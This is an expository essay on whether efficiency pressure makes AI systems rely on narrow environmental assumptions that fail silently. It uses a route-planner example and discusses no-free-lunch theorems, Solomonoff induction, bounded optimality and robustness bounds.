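# Does the cost of generality push advanced AI toward narrow assumptions about its environment that fail quietly?

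## The claim in three steps

An artificial intelligence (AI) system's environment is everything outside the system that affects whether its outputs succeed, including data sources, tools, users, physical conditions and other agents. A system's generality is the range of environments in which it performs well. People in AI have long argued that generality is expensive, so developers who need to save money end up with systems that rely on narrow assumptions about their environment. Such a system does well until its environment changes. In the pessimistic version of the argument, its output still looks ordinary after the change, and nobody notices that it is wrong.

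Suppose a route planner treats every street on its map as open. It needs no live reports of closures, so it costs little to build and answers quickly, and its routes are good on most days. When repair work closes a bridge, the planner still sends drivers to it exactly as it did the day before.

The argument has three steps:

1. Performing well in more environments costs more.
2. Efficiency pressure therefore leads systems to depend on assumptions about their environment.
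3. When one of those assumptions fails, the failure is quiet.

Each step can be true or false separately. If closure reports were free, step 1 would be false for this planner, though careless engineers might still leave them out. If the reports were expensive but the company bought them because stranded drivers cancel their subscriptions, step 1 would be true and step 2 false. A company that skipped the reports could still flag any route on which several drivers in a row turn back. Its planner would depend on its assumption, but the company would notice when the assumption failed.

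"Efficiency pressure" in step 2 means any selection for using less data, computation, time or money, or fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a trained model). Engineers apply it when they work to a budget, and customers apply it when they pick the cheaper product. Training can also apply it if the procedure favours solutions that use less.

How much storage and computation generality requires in step 1 depends a lot on how the planner is designed. In a town with 30 streets, each either open or closed, a planner that looks up its answers needs one stored table of routes if every street is open. To cover every combination of closures, it would need 2^30 tables, a little over a billion. A planner that searches the map for each request needs no tables, and one short program handles any combination. But it has to do more computation on every request, and it needs live reports of closures.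 It also assumes that those reports are up to date.

It also matters how broadly "more environments" is meant. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), describe intelligence as an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and their formal definition includes every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. The no-free-lunch theorems bear on that extreme because they concern performance across all possible problems. A planner doesn't need to work in every town a computer could simulate, so step 1 is more interesting as a claim about the towns that drivers actually visit.

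### Where an assumption sits

An environmental assumption is a condition the environment must meet for the system's method to work, whether or not anyone wrote it down. For example, the assumption that every street is open could enter a planner in three ways.

Engineers can design in the assumption that every street is open by writing a program that has no place for closures. The planner can learn it if the engineers train it on a year of recorded trips during which no bridge ever closed. Or an operator can state it, by including the sentence "all streets are open today" in the instructions to a planner that runs on a language model. An auditor may find the designed-in assumption in the code or the specification. The stated one is in plain text, so the auditor only has to check whether it is true. The learned one is harder to find because it isn't written down, and it may show up only when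 somebody tests the planner with a bridge closed.

A learner cannot do without assumptions, so having them is not in itself a defect. A thousand recorded trips over an open bridge fit the rules "the bridge is open" and "the bridge is open except during repairs" equally well, so the learner cannot tell from the recordings alone which rule to use tomorrow. It chooses using its inductive bias, which is its preference for some explanations over others that fit the same data equally well. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) credits an early version of this argument to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who counted factual knowledge of the domain and a preference for simplicity among the useful biases. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, Baxter (2011) wrote that the set of explanations open to the learner has to be large enough to contain a good one, yet small enough for the learner to find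 it with a reasonable amount of data.

A narrow assumption can still be correct. *How to Shift Bias*, a paper on learning algorithms, calls a bias strong when it steers the learner towards relatively few candidates and correct when it lets the learner reach the right one. For example, "every street is open" is a strong assumption, but it is a good one in a town with no bridges and no roadworks. Since every learner has assumptions, step 2 has to be the claim that efficiency pressure makes systems depend on more assumptions, or on shakier ones, than they would otherwise.

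For learned assumptions, the comparison is often between two ways of solving the same training tasks. One planner might learn "to get across the river, take the High Bridge", while another might learn to search whatever map and closure list it receives. If both do equally or almost equally well on the training trips, but only the second works on new trips of the same kind, then the first is a narrow solution and the second a general one. Which solution a model learns might depend on task diversity, meaning how many different tasks, or how wide a range of them, engineers train it on. For example, they could train it on trips in one town or in four hundred.

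### What happens when it fails

The bridge is open or closed, and an alarm sounds or does not, which gives four outcomes for a driver whose route crosses it.

| | No alarm | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Bridge open** | Normal working: the driver arrives | False alarm: the planner warns of a closure that does not exist |
| **Bridge closed** | Quiet failure: the driver follows the route to the barrier | Loud failure: the route is useless, and the planner or its monitoring flags it |

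A driver whose route stays on one side of the river arrives safely even though the assumption is false. That is a general point about changed conditions. Researchers speak of distribution shift when the conditions a system meets in use differ from those of its training or testing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes this as

$$P_{\text{train}}(x, y) \neq P_{\text{deploy}}(x, y),$$

where *x* is the input (a request for a route) and *y* the correct answer (a route that works). The paper adds that a difference alone does not establish failure, since it depends on what changed and on how robust the system is. The formula also covers two quite different events. If tourists arrive and ask for routes to the beach, the mix of requests changes. If the bridge closes, the requests may look just as they did yesterday while the right answers to them have changed. Inspecting the requests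 would reveal the tourists and miss the bridge.

A system is brittle when a small or ordinary change in its environment causes a large loss of performance. A planner that loses half its routes when one bridge closes is brittle whether or not it warns anyone, so evidence of brittleness alone is not evidence for step 3.

What counts as an alarm takes some care. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *FailureAtlas*, a catalogue of faults in the software that relays requests to language models, call a failure loud if standard monitoring picks up a signal such as a crash or an error code. A silent one returns the code for success and passes every health check while the content is wrong. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of one language-model agent in everyday operation, casts the net wider and counts cases in which an error signal existed somewhere but never reached a person in usable form.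 The second test is the more practical one, because an error message in a log that nobody opens protects nobody. An alarm, then, is a signal that reaches a person or a program able to act on it. A quiet failure is one that neither the system nor the usual monitoring signals in that sense when it happens. (In older engineering usage a "silent" failure can mean that a system stops and delivers nothing, which is often the safe thing for it to do.)

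The words "when it happens" also matter. The driver at the barrier soon finds out that the route is blocked, but the planner's operator may not, because the server delivered a route on time and recorded a success. The next hundred drivers get the same directions.

A system's stated confidence could serve as an alarm if it drops when conditions change. A system is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, if the planner gives each of 100 routes a 95 per cent chance of being passable, about 95 of them should be. If fewer are, the planner is overconfident. A planner that is well calibrated over a whole year can still fail quietly, because the five bad routes in each hundred may all fall in the few weeks when the bridge is closed, while the planner reports 95 per cent confidence in each of them.

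### Where the claim comes from

The argument owes much of its current form to Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who argued in 2023 that an agent able to pursue any goal would need a prohibitive amount of computation. Writers on AI often picture an agent with three separate parts: a model of the world, a planner, and a reward function that scores outcomes. Changing the reward function gives the same agent a different goal. But planning from scratch at every step takes an enormous amount of computation, Millidge noted, so engineers train a policy, a direct mapping from situations to actions, which does much of the planning in advance. The policy takes little computation to run, but it may be very bad for any other reward. Engineers can save more computation by letting the model of the world keep only the information that matters for the current reward, but the agent cannot later recover what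 training leaves out. On this account, real systems fall somewhere between specialised agents that need little computation and flexible agents that need a lot. Much depends on how steeply the computation rises with flexibility, which Millidge left open.

Extending Millidge's argument from goals to environments takes one more step. If the bridge never closed during training, knowing whether it was open never helped to predict an arrival time, so a learner that saves effort gains nothing by tracking it. This extension seems plausible, but the original argument does not cover whether the resulting failures would be quiet.

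In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that a system which concentrates its resources on a few tasks will usually beat one that spreads the same resources over many, and that users will neglect models that are too costly or too inaccurate in the domains that matter to them. They welcome this and recommend building specialists. They also report an objection from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. On their view, a brain is extremely general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a very small share of possible problems. Both sides can be right, because the objection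 is about a learner with unlimited resources and the reply is about one with limited resources, which is the case step 1 covers.

The idea of quiet failure comes from a separate, older paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016). They set out five research problems about accidents in machine learning. One was how to stop systems from making bad decisions, "particularly silent and unpredictable bad decisions", when inputs differ from those in training. In their running example, a cleaning robot trained on factory floors uses the same harsh materials in an office. In such cases, they wrote, a system may perform poorly and also "wrongly assume" that it is performing well. A safety check that relies on a trained model, such as one that detects whether a path is clear, can fail silently for the same reason.

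Amodei and colleagues wanted a system in changed conditions to perform well often, which requires generality, and to detect when it is performing badly, so that it fails loudly. A system could meet the second demand without meeting the first. They also explained why statistical corrections for changed conditions do not settle the matter. A common method re-weights the training examples to match the new mix of inputs, assuming that the link from inputs to correct answers has stayed the same. In use there are few or no correct answers to compare with, so nobody can test that assumption, and they warned that relying on it could itself lead to silent failures. In the planner example, this is again the difference between the tourists and the bridge. The 2016 paper does not blame the problem on the cost of generality. That link comes from combining the paper with arguments like Millidge's.

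### The bitter lesson

The best-known opposing argument is Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that can use more computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin".

Sutton's reason is economic. Researchers tend to work as if their computation were fixed, in which case building in what people already know about a problem is one of the few ways to do better. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and vastly more of it becomes available within a little more than the length of a typical project. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but then progress levels off and a method that relies on search or learning overtakes it. Sutton describes this pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He would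 leave out even simple built-in ideas about space and objects, because he thinks the world is endlessly complex and a system needs methods for discovering that complexity.

In the planner example, the firm that hard-codes open streets saves money this year. A rival trains its planner on the movements of every vehicle in the country, pays far more at the start, and gets a product that handles closures nobody thought to list. The rival can also spread its costs over every town it serves, while makers of one-town planners each pay to learn the same things about traffic. If this is the usual pattern, efficiency pressure works against narrow assumptions over a long enough period, and step 2 is wrong about the direction of that pressure.

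This objection is serious, but it applies more directly to assumptions that designers build in than to those a system learns. A general method can produce a narrow system. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel relayed an example from the philosopher Toby Ord. MuZero, a Google DeepMind program, was a general framework for training players, but each player it produced specialised in a single game. Sutton replied that the designers had not been aiming for one player across games, and that the idea itself was totally general. But he also said that gradient descent, the step-by-step error reduction used to train neural networks, finds a solution to the problems it has seen, and that when several solutions exist, nothing in the algorithm favours one that generalises well. That comes close to conceding that learned assumptions can be narrow, although he attributes this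 to the algorithm, not to the cost of generality.

Goldfeder and colleagues accept the bitter lesson, but say that a lesson about domain knowledge does not undermine their case for concentrating on a single domain. In their example, engineers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that predicts protein shapes, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins. Whether general models have displaced specialised ones is an empirical question.

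Sutton's more recent work includes an idea similar to step 1. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes the "big world hypothesis" that he shares with his former student Javed. Under this hypothesis, the world is massively more complex than any agent, so an agent's approximations need continuous updating. On this view, generality can't be built in beforehand, and the system has to keep learning while in use. A planner that did so would soon stop sending cars to the closed bridge, provided it received reports of the barrier. It could not learn from a failure that left no trace in its experience.

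### What would count as evidence

A test of step 1 has to compare systems that use the same amount of data and computation. It would support the step if a broader system did worse than a narrower one in the environments the narrower one was built for, or needed more data or computation to match it there. It would count against the step if adding environments left performance unchanged or improved it without using more resources. A huge general model that beats a small specialist does not settle the matter either way, because the two use different amounts of resources.

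Finding a narrow assumption in a deployed system is weak support for step 2. The planner's engineers may have been careless, or its training data may have contained no closures, and spending more on a larger model would not have helped. Better evidence would come from varying only the pressure, by shrinking the model, cutting the training data or compressing the finished system, and seeing whether its dependence on the assumption grows. That dependence could instead shrink. In a large town, even the single table of routes for open streets could take up more room than a short program that searches the map, so pressure to be compact might lead a learner to the general solution.

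Step 3 requires two measurements at once, one of whether the output failed and one of whether anything signalled it. The quantity of interest is

$$P(\text{no alarm} \mid \text{assumption false, output wrong}),$$

and a high value supports the step. A system that stops, asks for help or lowers its stated confidence when the bridge closes counts against it, and so does ordinary monitoring that catches the error in time. A test that reports only a drop in accuracy leaves the quantity unknown. Lists of past incidents are a poor guide to it as well. Pandey and Singh observe that loud failures get fixed because monitoring catches them, while silent ones persist because nothing flags them, so the quiet failures on any such list are the ones that somebody eventually found by other means.

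## What no-free-lunch theorems prove about general learners

People who argue that a learner must give up a lot to be general often cite the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results from the 1990s about learning. The simplest version is a counting argument. A learner has to find a function that assigns one of $k$ values to each of $n$ points, and it is given the correct value at $m$ of them. Exactly $k^{n-m}$ functions fit those $m$ values. At any other point, each of the $k$ values occurs in exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of those functions.

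The proof counts the functions that fit the observations. Each is fixed at the $m$ seen points and can take any of $k$ values at each of the other $n-m$, so there are $k^{n-m}$ of them. Of these, $k^{n-m-1}$ take any given value at a particular unseen point, and this number is the same for every value. If all functions are equally likely, the observations therefore carry no information about the unseen points, and any guess at the value of one is right with probability $1/k$.

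Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, work through a case in which $n$ and $k$ are both 19. The points and the values are the numbers from 0 to 18. The learner sees that $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$, and has to predict $f(0)$. Most people would guess 0, from the rule $f_1(x)=x$. But $19^{16}$ functions, about 288 quintillion, fit the three observations, and each of the 19 possible values of $f(0)$ occurs in $19^{15}$ of them, about 15 quintillion. One function that gives 9 instead of 0 is

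$$f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) \pmod{19},$$

where "mod 19" means keeping only the remainder after division by 19. The added product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so $f_2$ agrees with $f_1$ at exactly the three points the learner has seen.

Statistical learning theory recommends choosing from a small set of candidates but doesn't specify which one. The reason for using a small set is that a rule from it probably does about as well on new data as it did in training. An obvious objection to $f_2$ is that cubics are flexible enough to fit almost anything. There are 130,321 cubics of this kind (counting simpler polynomials among them) and only 361 straight lines. But $f_2$ also belongs to a set of just 361, the cubics that begin $x^3-4x^2$. That set looks contrived, and Ebtekar and colleagues ask why. Without a prior preference for lines, there is no reason to favor one set of 361 over the other.

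### Learning from past problems

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same count applies when a learner tries to use past problems to predict which functions will come up, for example by expecting straight lines more often than cubics that begin $x^3-4x^2$. Suppose there are $N$ problems, each of them a whole function, and the learner has seen the first $m$ in full. If we number the $k^n$ possible functions, the series of problems is itself a function from a problem's place in the series to its number, so the counting theorem applies to it. Exactly $k^{(N-m)n}$ continuations fit the past, and each of the $k^n$ possible next functions occurs in $k^{(N-m-1)n}$ of them, so on this count a learner that has seen a thousand straight lines has no reason to expect another.

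The theorems apply to evolution too. In a thought experiment, each creature in an infinite population is born with some function on the 19 points, and a daily test kills every creature that answers wrong. After tests at 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors get those three right. But if the first generation was a uniform sample of all possible functions, only one survivor in 19 passes a fourth test at a new point. The population needs an initial bias to do better than chance. Ebtekar and colleagues think physics supplied one, because molecules form simple circuits more easily than complicated ones.

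### What the average leaves out

David Wolpert circulated an early version of these results in 1992. Cullen Schaffer published a "conservation law" for performance on new cases in 1994, and Wolpert published the standard version of his results in 1996. In 1997, Wolpert and William Macready published similar theorems for optimisation, the search for the best of many possible solutions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the learning version with an example. Someone predicts on three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only what happened on the mornings before. There are eight possible histories and 128 ways of turning past mornings into predictions. Each of the 128 makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last.

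Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Specialists are learning algorithms too, so this result doesn't show that they beat generalists. On the average used in the theorem, both do exactly as well as guessing.

The losses can also be spread very thinly. Suppose a learner has seen a function's values at three of the 19 points and, if they lie on a straight line, predicts that line everywhere else. For each of the 361 linear functions, it is right at all 16 unseen points. The theorem requires it to compensate by doing worse than chance on other functions. But there are $19^{19}$ functions in all, about $2\times10^{24}$, so its average accuracy on the others only has to fall below 1/19 by about $2\times10^{-22}$. Nearly all of the others are lists of numbers with no pattern, which no learner could predict anyway.

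A learner can therefore do very well on every problem that has a pattern, while its offsetting losses fall almost entirely on problems that have none. Wolpert did not deny this, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote his 1996 warning that he was not claiming algorithms are equivalent "in practice, in the real world". In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert expressed an algorithm's performance as an inner product of two lists, each with one entry for every possible target function. Roughly, one list gives the probability of each target and the other gives how well the algorithm suits it. An algorithm does well if it suits the targets that actually occur, and there may be many such targets.

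Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that the targets that occur in practice share a lot of structure. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Fewer than one in a million strings of bits can be produced by a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string, so a data set drawn uniformly at random almost never compresses. Real data sets usually compress well. They also found that neural networks favour simple patterns well outside the field they were designed for. They took tables of data, on flight delays for example, and turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column. A network designed for photographs still learned to predict the right labels, although the pictures had no spatial structure. The probability that GPT-3, a language model from 2020,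 gave to a number sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it, and even untrained language models with random parameters favoured simple sequences.

One of their experiments bears directly on step 1. They averaged the outputs of a small image network that does well on small data sets and a large one that does well on large data sets. They penalized the large network's share, so that the combination relied more on the small network unless the data required otherwise. The combination did well at both sizes, which gave it wider scope than either network with little loss of accuracy, but it requires training and running both.

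Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the theorems "should play no part" in debates about inductive bias. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that data are simple only relative to some language for describing them, and that an argument from past success is subject to the theorem about past problems. That reply seems philosophically right, but it applies equally to the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow. Anyone willing to rely on experience at all can accept the evidence that real problems share structure. Given that structure, the theorems alone don't show that a general learner must perform poorly in our world.

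### Learners that take their assumption as an input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that any fixed procedure from data to conclusions has a bias, but point out that most standard algorithms are not procedures of that kind, because they need a model (a set of candidate rules) as well as data. For example, one common method picks whichever candidate makes the fewest errors on the training data. From the same three observations, it returns $f_1$ if the model is the set of straight lines and $f_2$ if the model is the set of cubics that begin $x^3-4x^2$.

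The theorems apply to the method together with one particular set of candidate rules. The method itself is justified relative to any set it is given, because under suitable conditions and with enough data it comes close to the best rule in that set. Picking the rule with the most errors has no such guarantee. Somebody still has to supply the set, but this usually takes only knowledge of the particular problem. For example, engineers building a route planner need to know something about streets, but they don't need a theory of why the universe is orderly.

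Sterkenburg and Grünwald also extract a weaker theorem that needs no average over all functions. Any procedure that takes only data does badly in some situation where another procedure does well. So no procedure is universal, but some can still be strictly more general than others. They report results by the philosopher Gordon Belot on learners that predict endless sequences of zeros and ones. For every computable learner, there is another that succeeds wherever the first does and in further situations as well, although the results leave open how much extra data or computation the more general learner needs.

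### What a universal predictor loses to a specialist

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, described a predictor that considers every computable pattern. Solomonoff induction, as people now call it, starts from all possible programs and gives short ones more weight. *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) writes the probability of a string of data $x$ as

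$$P(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-|p|}.$$

Here $U$ is a fixed universal computer, the sum runs over programs $p$ whose output begins with $x$, and $|p|$ is a program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves its weight. The probability that the next symbol is $a$ is $P(xa)/P(x)$. Each new symbol rules out the programs that output something else, and the shortest remaining programs largely determine the prediction. In the 19-point example, this predictor would probably favour $f_1$, which has a shorter program in any ordinary language. It would still give $f_2$ some weight and could switch to it after a fourth observation.

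A general predictor that keeps alternatives in reserve can do worse than a specialist, but only by a limited amount that is easy to calculate. Suppose the general predictor gives the specialist a share $w$ of its initial weight. The probability it assigns to whatever happens is then at least $w$ times the probability the specialist assigns. Measure each predictor's loss in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability it gave to the actual events. The general predictor's loss can exceed the specialist's by at most $\log_2(1/w)$. For example, suppose a specialist is certain that a bridge will stay open, and a general predictor gives it half of its weight. As long as the bridge stays open, the general predictor's total loss over all the days is at most one bit more than the specialist's. If the bridge closes, the specialist's loss is infinite because it gave that event zero probability.

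In Solomonoff induction a specialist's weight depends on the length of its program, so the bound is loose for a specialist with a lot of code. Ebtekar and colleagues tighten it by giving the universal predictor access to background information $q$, which might be everything on the web and on the local disks. Short programs can then fetch whatever is already available. For a specialist $\mu_p$ with program $p$, their Theorem 3 implies that

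$$L(M^q, x) - L(\mu_p, x) \le MI^q(p:x) + c,$$

where $L$ is the total loss on the data $x$, $M^q$ is the universal predictor with access to $q$, and $c$ is a constant that depends only on the choice of $U$. The term $MI^q(p:x)$ is the information about $x$ that $p$ contains and $q$ lacks. In other words, it is the number of bits the universal predictor would save on $x$ if it could read the specialist's program as well.

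The proof is short. A universal predictor that can read $p$ can imitate the specialist, so it does at most a constant number of bits worse. Letting it read $q$ too makes it worse by at most another constant. Ebtekar and colleagues define the information term as the remaining gap, between a universal predictor that reads both $p$ and $q$ and one that reads only $q$.

This puts a numerical limit on the cost of generality. Say a town will close its bridge for one month next year, any month is equally likely, and only the specialist's engineers know which one. That knowledge amounts to $\log_2 12$, or about 3.6 bits, so the universal predictor's loss over the year exceeds the specialist's by at most roughly that much, plus the constant. A million lines of code about traffic add nothing to the gap if the universal predictor can look up the same facts or if those facts have no bearing on the bridge.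 Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that a short program cannot be expected to create such information from nothing, even with random numbers. The specialist's engineers must therefore have got it from somewhere, and they could give it to the universal predictor too.

The bound is less helpful to someone building a real system, because it covers predictors that state probabilities, whereas a planner has to commit to a route. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a sequence on which the universal predictor is always wrong if it must commit to one answer each time, although one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" would be right at least half the time. They doubt that such a sequence would arise naturally, because constructing it requires the universal predictor itself.

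An older worry is that the bound depends on the choice of computer, $U$. Changing $U$ alters the bound only by a constant, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes, but that constant can be large compared with three observations. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that computable approximations to the method do not always converge with one another, so a practical version may lose the ideal's attractive universality. Ebtekar and colleagues answer the worry about $U$ by putting every language the observer already has into $q$, but the problem with approximations remains.

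The largest omission is computing time. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, because no program can tell in general which other programs will ever produce a given output. Ebtekar and colleagues deliberately set computing time aside. They remark that with infinite computation, "perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer", the network design behind current language models. One approximation runs all programs in parallel and gives each program of $n$ bits a share $2^{-n}$ of the time. Matching a fast specialist only 100 bits long would then take about $10^{30}$ times as long as running the specialist. So a general learner can lose little predictive accuracy when computation is unlimited, but how large its disadvantage is when computation is limited is a separate question. Ebtekar and colleagues think that large neural networks have moved some way towards universal induction,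 though they call the evidence preliminary.

### Arguments from the theorems to specialisation

Goldfeder and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion. They cite no free lunch to support the point that an algorithm outperforms others by fitting its target problem, then infer that "generality is intractable". The point about fit is correct, but a learner can fit many problems at once if the problems share structure, and the theorems don't establish whether they do. They also extend their case for concentrating resources to the limit, where a fixed amount of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. This works against definitions of intelligence that require competence at anything computable, as long as each task needs its own share of energy. It is a weak argument against a planner that handles a billion combinations of closures with one search program.

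The paper's own examples leave room for this. It accepts that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have something in common, and hurts when they compete for the same parameters. It also allows that a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry might match a protein specialist if it recovers specialisation internally, for instance by sending each request to a dedicated part. This is a large exception, because a system with such parts is general to its users, however much storage it needs. The paper's better argument, which does not rely on no-free-lunch theorems, is that planning in arbitrary environments is computationally hard in the worst case.

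Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, uses the theorems to argue that no learning is general independent of a particular mix of tasks. He argues that an algorithm that performs well on some tasks must perform "poorly" on the rest. In the 19-point example, however, performance on the rest can be only $2\times10^{-22}$ below chance.

Majumdar also offers a theorem about fragility, which would support a version of step 2 if it were true as stated. A system counts as general for a given mix of tasks only if it fails no more than a permitted share of them, say 5 per cent. Majumdar claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix can make a system lose this status, but this is false for any system that fails less than the permitted share. The proof works by adding tasks that the system fails, and it requires the added share to be larger than the permitted 5 per cent. If a system currently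 fails 1 per cent of its tasks, changing less than 4 per cent of the mix cannot push its failures above 5 per cent.

Another theorem in the paper is that a system's worst average score over all possible mixes of tasks equals its score on its worst task. This is true because the worst mix consists of only that task. But it does not rule out general systems, since a system that scored 99 per cent on every task would also score 99 per cent on every mix.

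In *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, Floridi (2025) conjectures that certainty multiplied by scope can never exceed a fixed constant, and lists no free lunch among the supporting results. Certainty is one minus the worst-case error rate, and scope is the Kolmogorov complexity of the inputs and outputs a system covers. The no-free-lunch theorems give the conjecture little support, since they concern average performance on unseen points and hold equally for small and large domains. The measure of scope is also doubtful. The set of all lists of whole numbers is infinite, but it has a very short description and therefore low Kolmogorov complexity, and a sorting program can be provably correct on every list in it. Floridi might answer that the conjecture covers only "sufficiently expressive" systems and that a sorting program isn't one, but then a lot depends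 on what that phrase means.

### From an unavoidable assumption to a quiet failure

Every learner that beats chance makes some assumption, but the assumption can be very broad. For example, the assumption that short programs are more likely covers every computable pattern.

An unavoidable assumption doesn't have to fail quietly, either. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) treats hallucination, a language model's tendency to produce plausible falsehoods, as a case of the generalisation problem that the no-free-lunch theorems describe. The theorems imply that a learner will be wrong on some problems, but not that it will be confident when it is wrong. A learner that gives each of the 19 values a probability of 1/19 at every unseen point is perfectly calibrated on the uniform average over functions. It is useless as a predictor, but its stated confidence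 would not mislead anyone.

The theorems do establish that training data alone cannot rule out a quiet failure. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with an invented word, "saferous", which means safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. The condition holds throughout training but stops holding when the system is in use. Engineers who train a model on safe answers have therefore also trained it on saferous answers, and no example in the data separates the two. Goldblum and colleagues likewise distinguish problems that a learner cannot learn from cases, like the closed bridge, in which a trained model meets new conditions.

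Even a universal predictor can fail when conditions change. If its only information is that a bridge has been open for $n$ days, the probability it assigns to a closure the next day tends to zero as $n$ grows. When the bridge closes after a long open period, the predictor has therefore given that closure almost no probability. Ebtekar and colleagues compare this with a predictor that restarts for each new episode and uses the past only as background information. Its probability of a change never falls below a fixed minimum, however long the bridge has stayed open. The drawback is that the guarantee on its total loss weakens in proportion to the number of episodes.

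## What theories of limited resources predict

Some theories, unlike the bounds on universal prediction, include a limit on time or memory, or a target that designers optimise. These theories are more directly relevant to step 2, from cost to narrow assumptions.

### The best program for a given machine

In classical decision theory, a rational agent always picks the action with the best expected result. But working out which action that is takes time, and a chess program that looked for the perfect move could take $10^{50}$ times too long. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian therefore compared whole programs instead of single actions. For a machine $M$ and a set $\mathbf{E}$ of environments, the bounded-optimal program is

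$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} p(E)\, V(l, M, E),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_M$ contains every program that $M$ can run, $p(E)$ is the probability of environment $E$, and $V$ is how well the program does there, including any harm from being slow.

Their main example is a machine that reads the address on a letter and has to send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. Suppose it can use three rules, with numbers that they give in a worked example: one scores 0.2 and takes two seconds, another scores 0.5 and takes five, and the last scores 0.7 and takes seven. Russell and Subramanian prove that if the deadline is known, the best program runs only the highest-scoring rule that finishes in time. With eight seconds per letter, that is the seven-second rule. If letters start to arrive every six seconds, the same program never finishes,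 although the five-second rule would still have scored 0.5. (This failure is loud, because the letters jam the machine.)

The best program therefore depends on the environments its designers expect. Whether it relies on a narrow assumption depends on how the resources needed to check the assumption compare with the expected loss from not checking. Suppose that having a route planner check for closures is equivalent to adding one minute to each trip, and that driving to a closed bridge takes 40 minutes longer than taking the detour from the start. The check is worthwhile only if the bridge is closed more than one day in 40. If it is closed one day in 100, the best program skips the check and assumes the bridge is open. But if the check were equivalent to adding only six seconds, the best program would include it at that closure rate.

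Bounded optimality thus supports step 2 for assumptions that would reduce performance more if dropped than if kept, and it gives no reason to expect other narrow assumptions. It also gives no weight to environments that the designers left out of $\mathbf{E}$.

Breadth can also require fairly little extra computing power. Russell and Subramanian construct "universal" programs that do nearly as well as possible whatever the time limit. Roughly, such a program runs quick methods first and slower ones later, so it has an answer ready whenever time runs out. A machine that is faster by a fixed factor makes up for the time spent on the quick methods.

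More recent work also includes the budget in its definitions. Majumdar measures generality as an average score over a mix of tasks at a stated budget, so calling a system general without naming the budget is incomplete. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) discusses AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent that allows for every computable environment, and notes that this ideal leaves out the savings from reusing the results of earlier computation. Such reuse counts against step 2, because a planner that has already analysed its map can use that analysis for every combination of closures, and each further combination adds little computation.

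### The price of a smooth fit

A network with about as many parameters as data points can usually fit all of them. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that fitting them smoothly takes many more. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. A network with a high constant can give very different answers to two nearly identical pictures. For $n$ data points in $d$ dimensions and a network $f$ with $p$ parameters, their law is roughly

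$$\operatorname{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the correct answers, meaning the variation that the inputs don't explain, and $\epsilon$ is how far the network's training error lies below that noise. When $p \approx n$, the bound is of order $\sqrt{d}$. From there, each quadrupling of the number of parameters halves the bound, which falls to a constant only at $p \approx nd$.

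The core of the proof starts with $n$ random labels of plus or minus one and a single function with Lipschitz constant $L$, chosen without looking at the labels. When the dimension $d$ is high, a smooth function has nearly the same value almost everywhere, so the probability that it fits all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ parameters can produce roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions. One of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, so $L$ must be at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

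The law requires inputs on which smooth functions are nearly constant, a property called isoperimetry. The answers must be noisy, and the network must fit them more closely than the noise justifies. The network's parameters must be bounded in size, and its output must vary smoothly with them.

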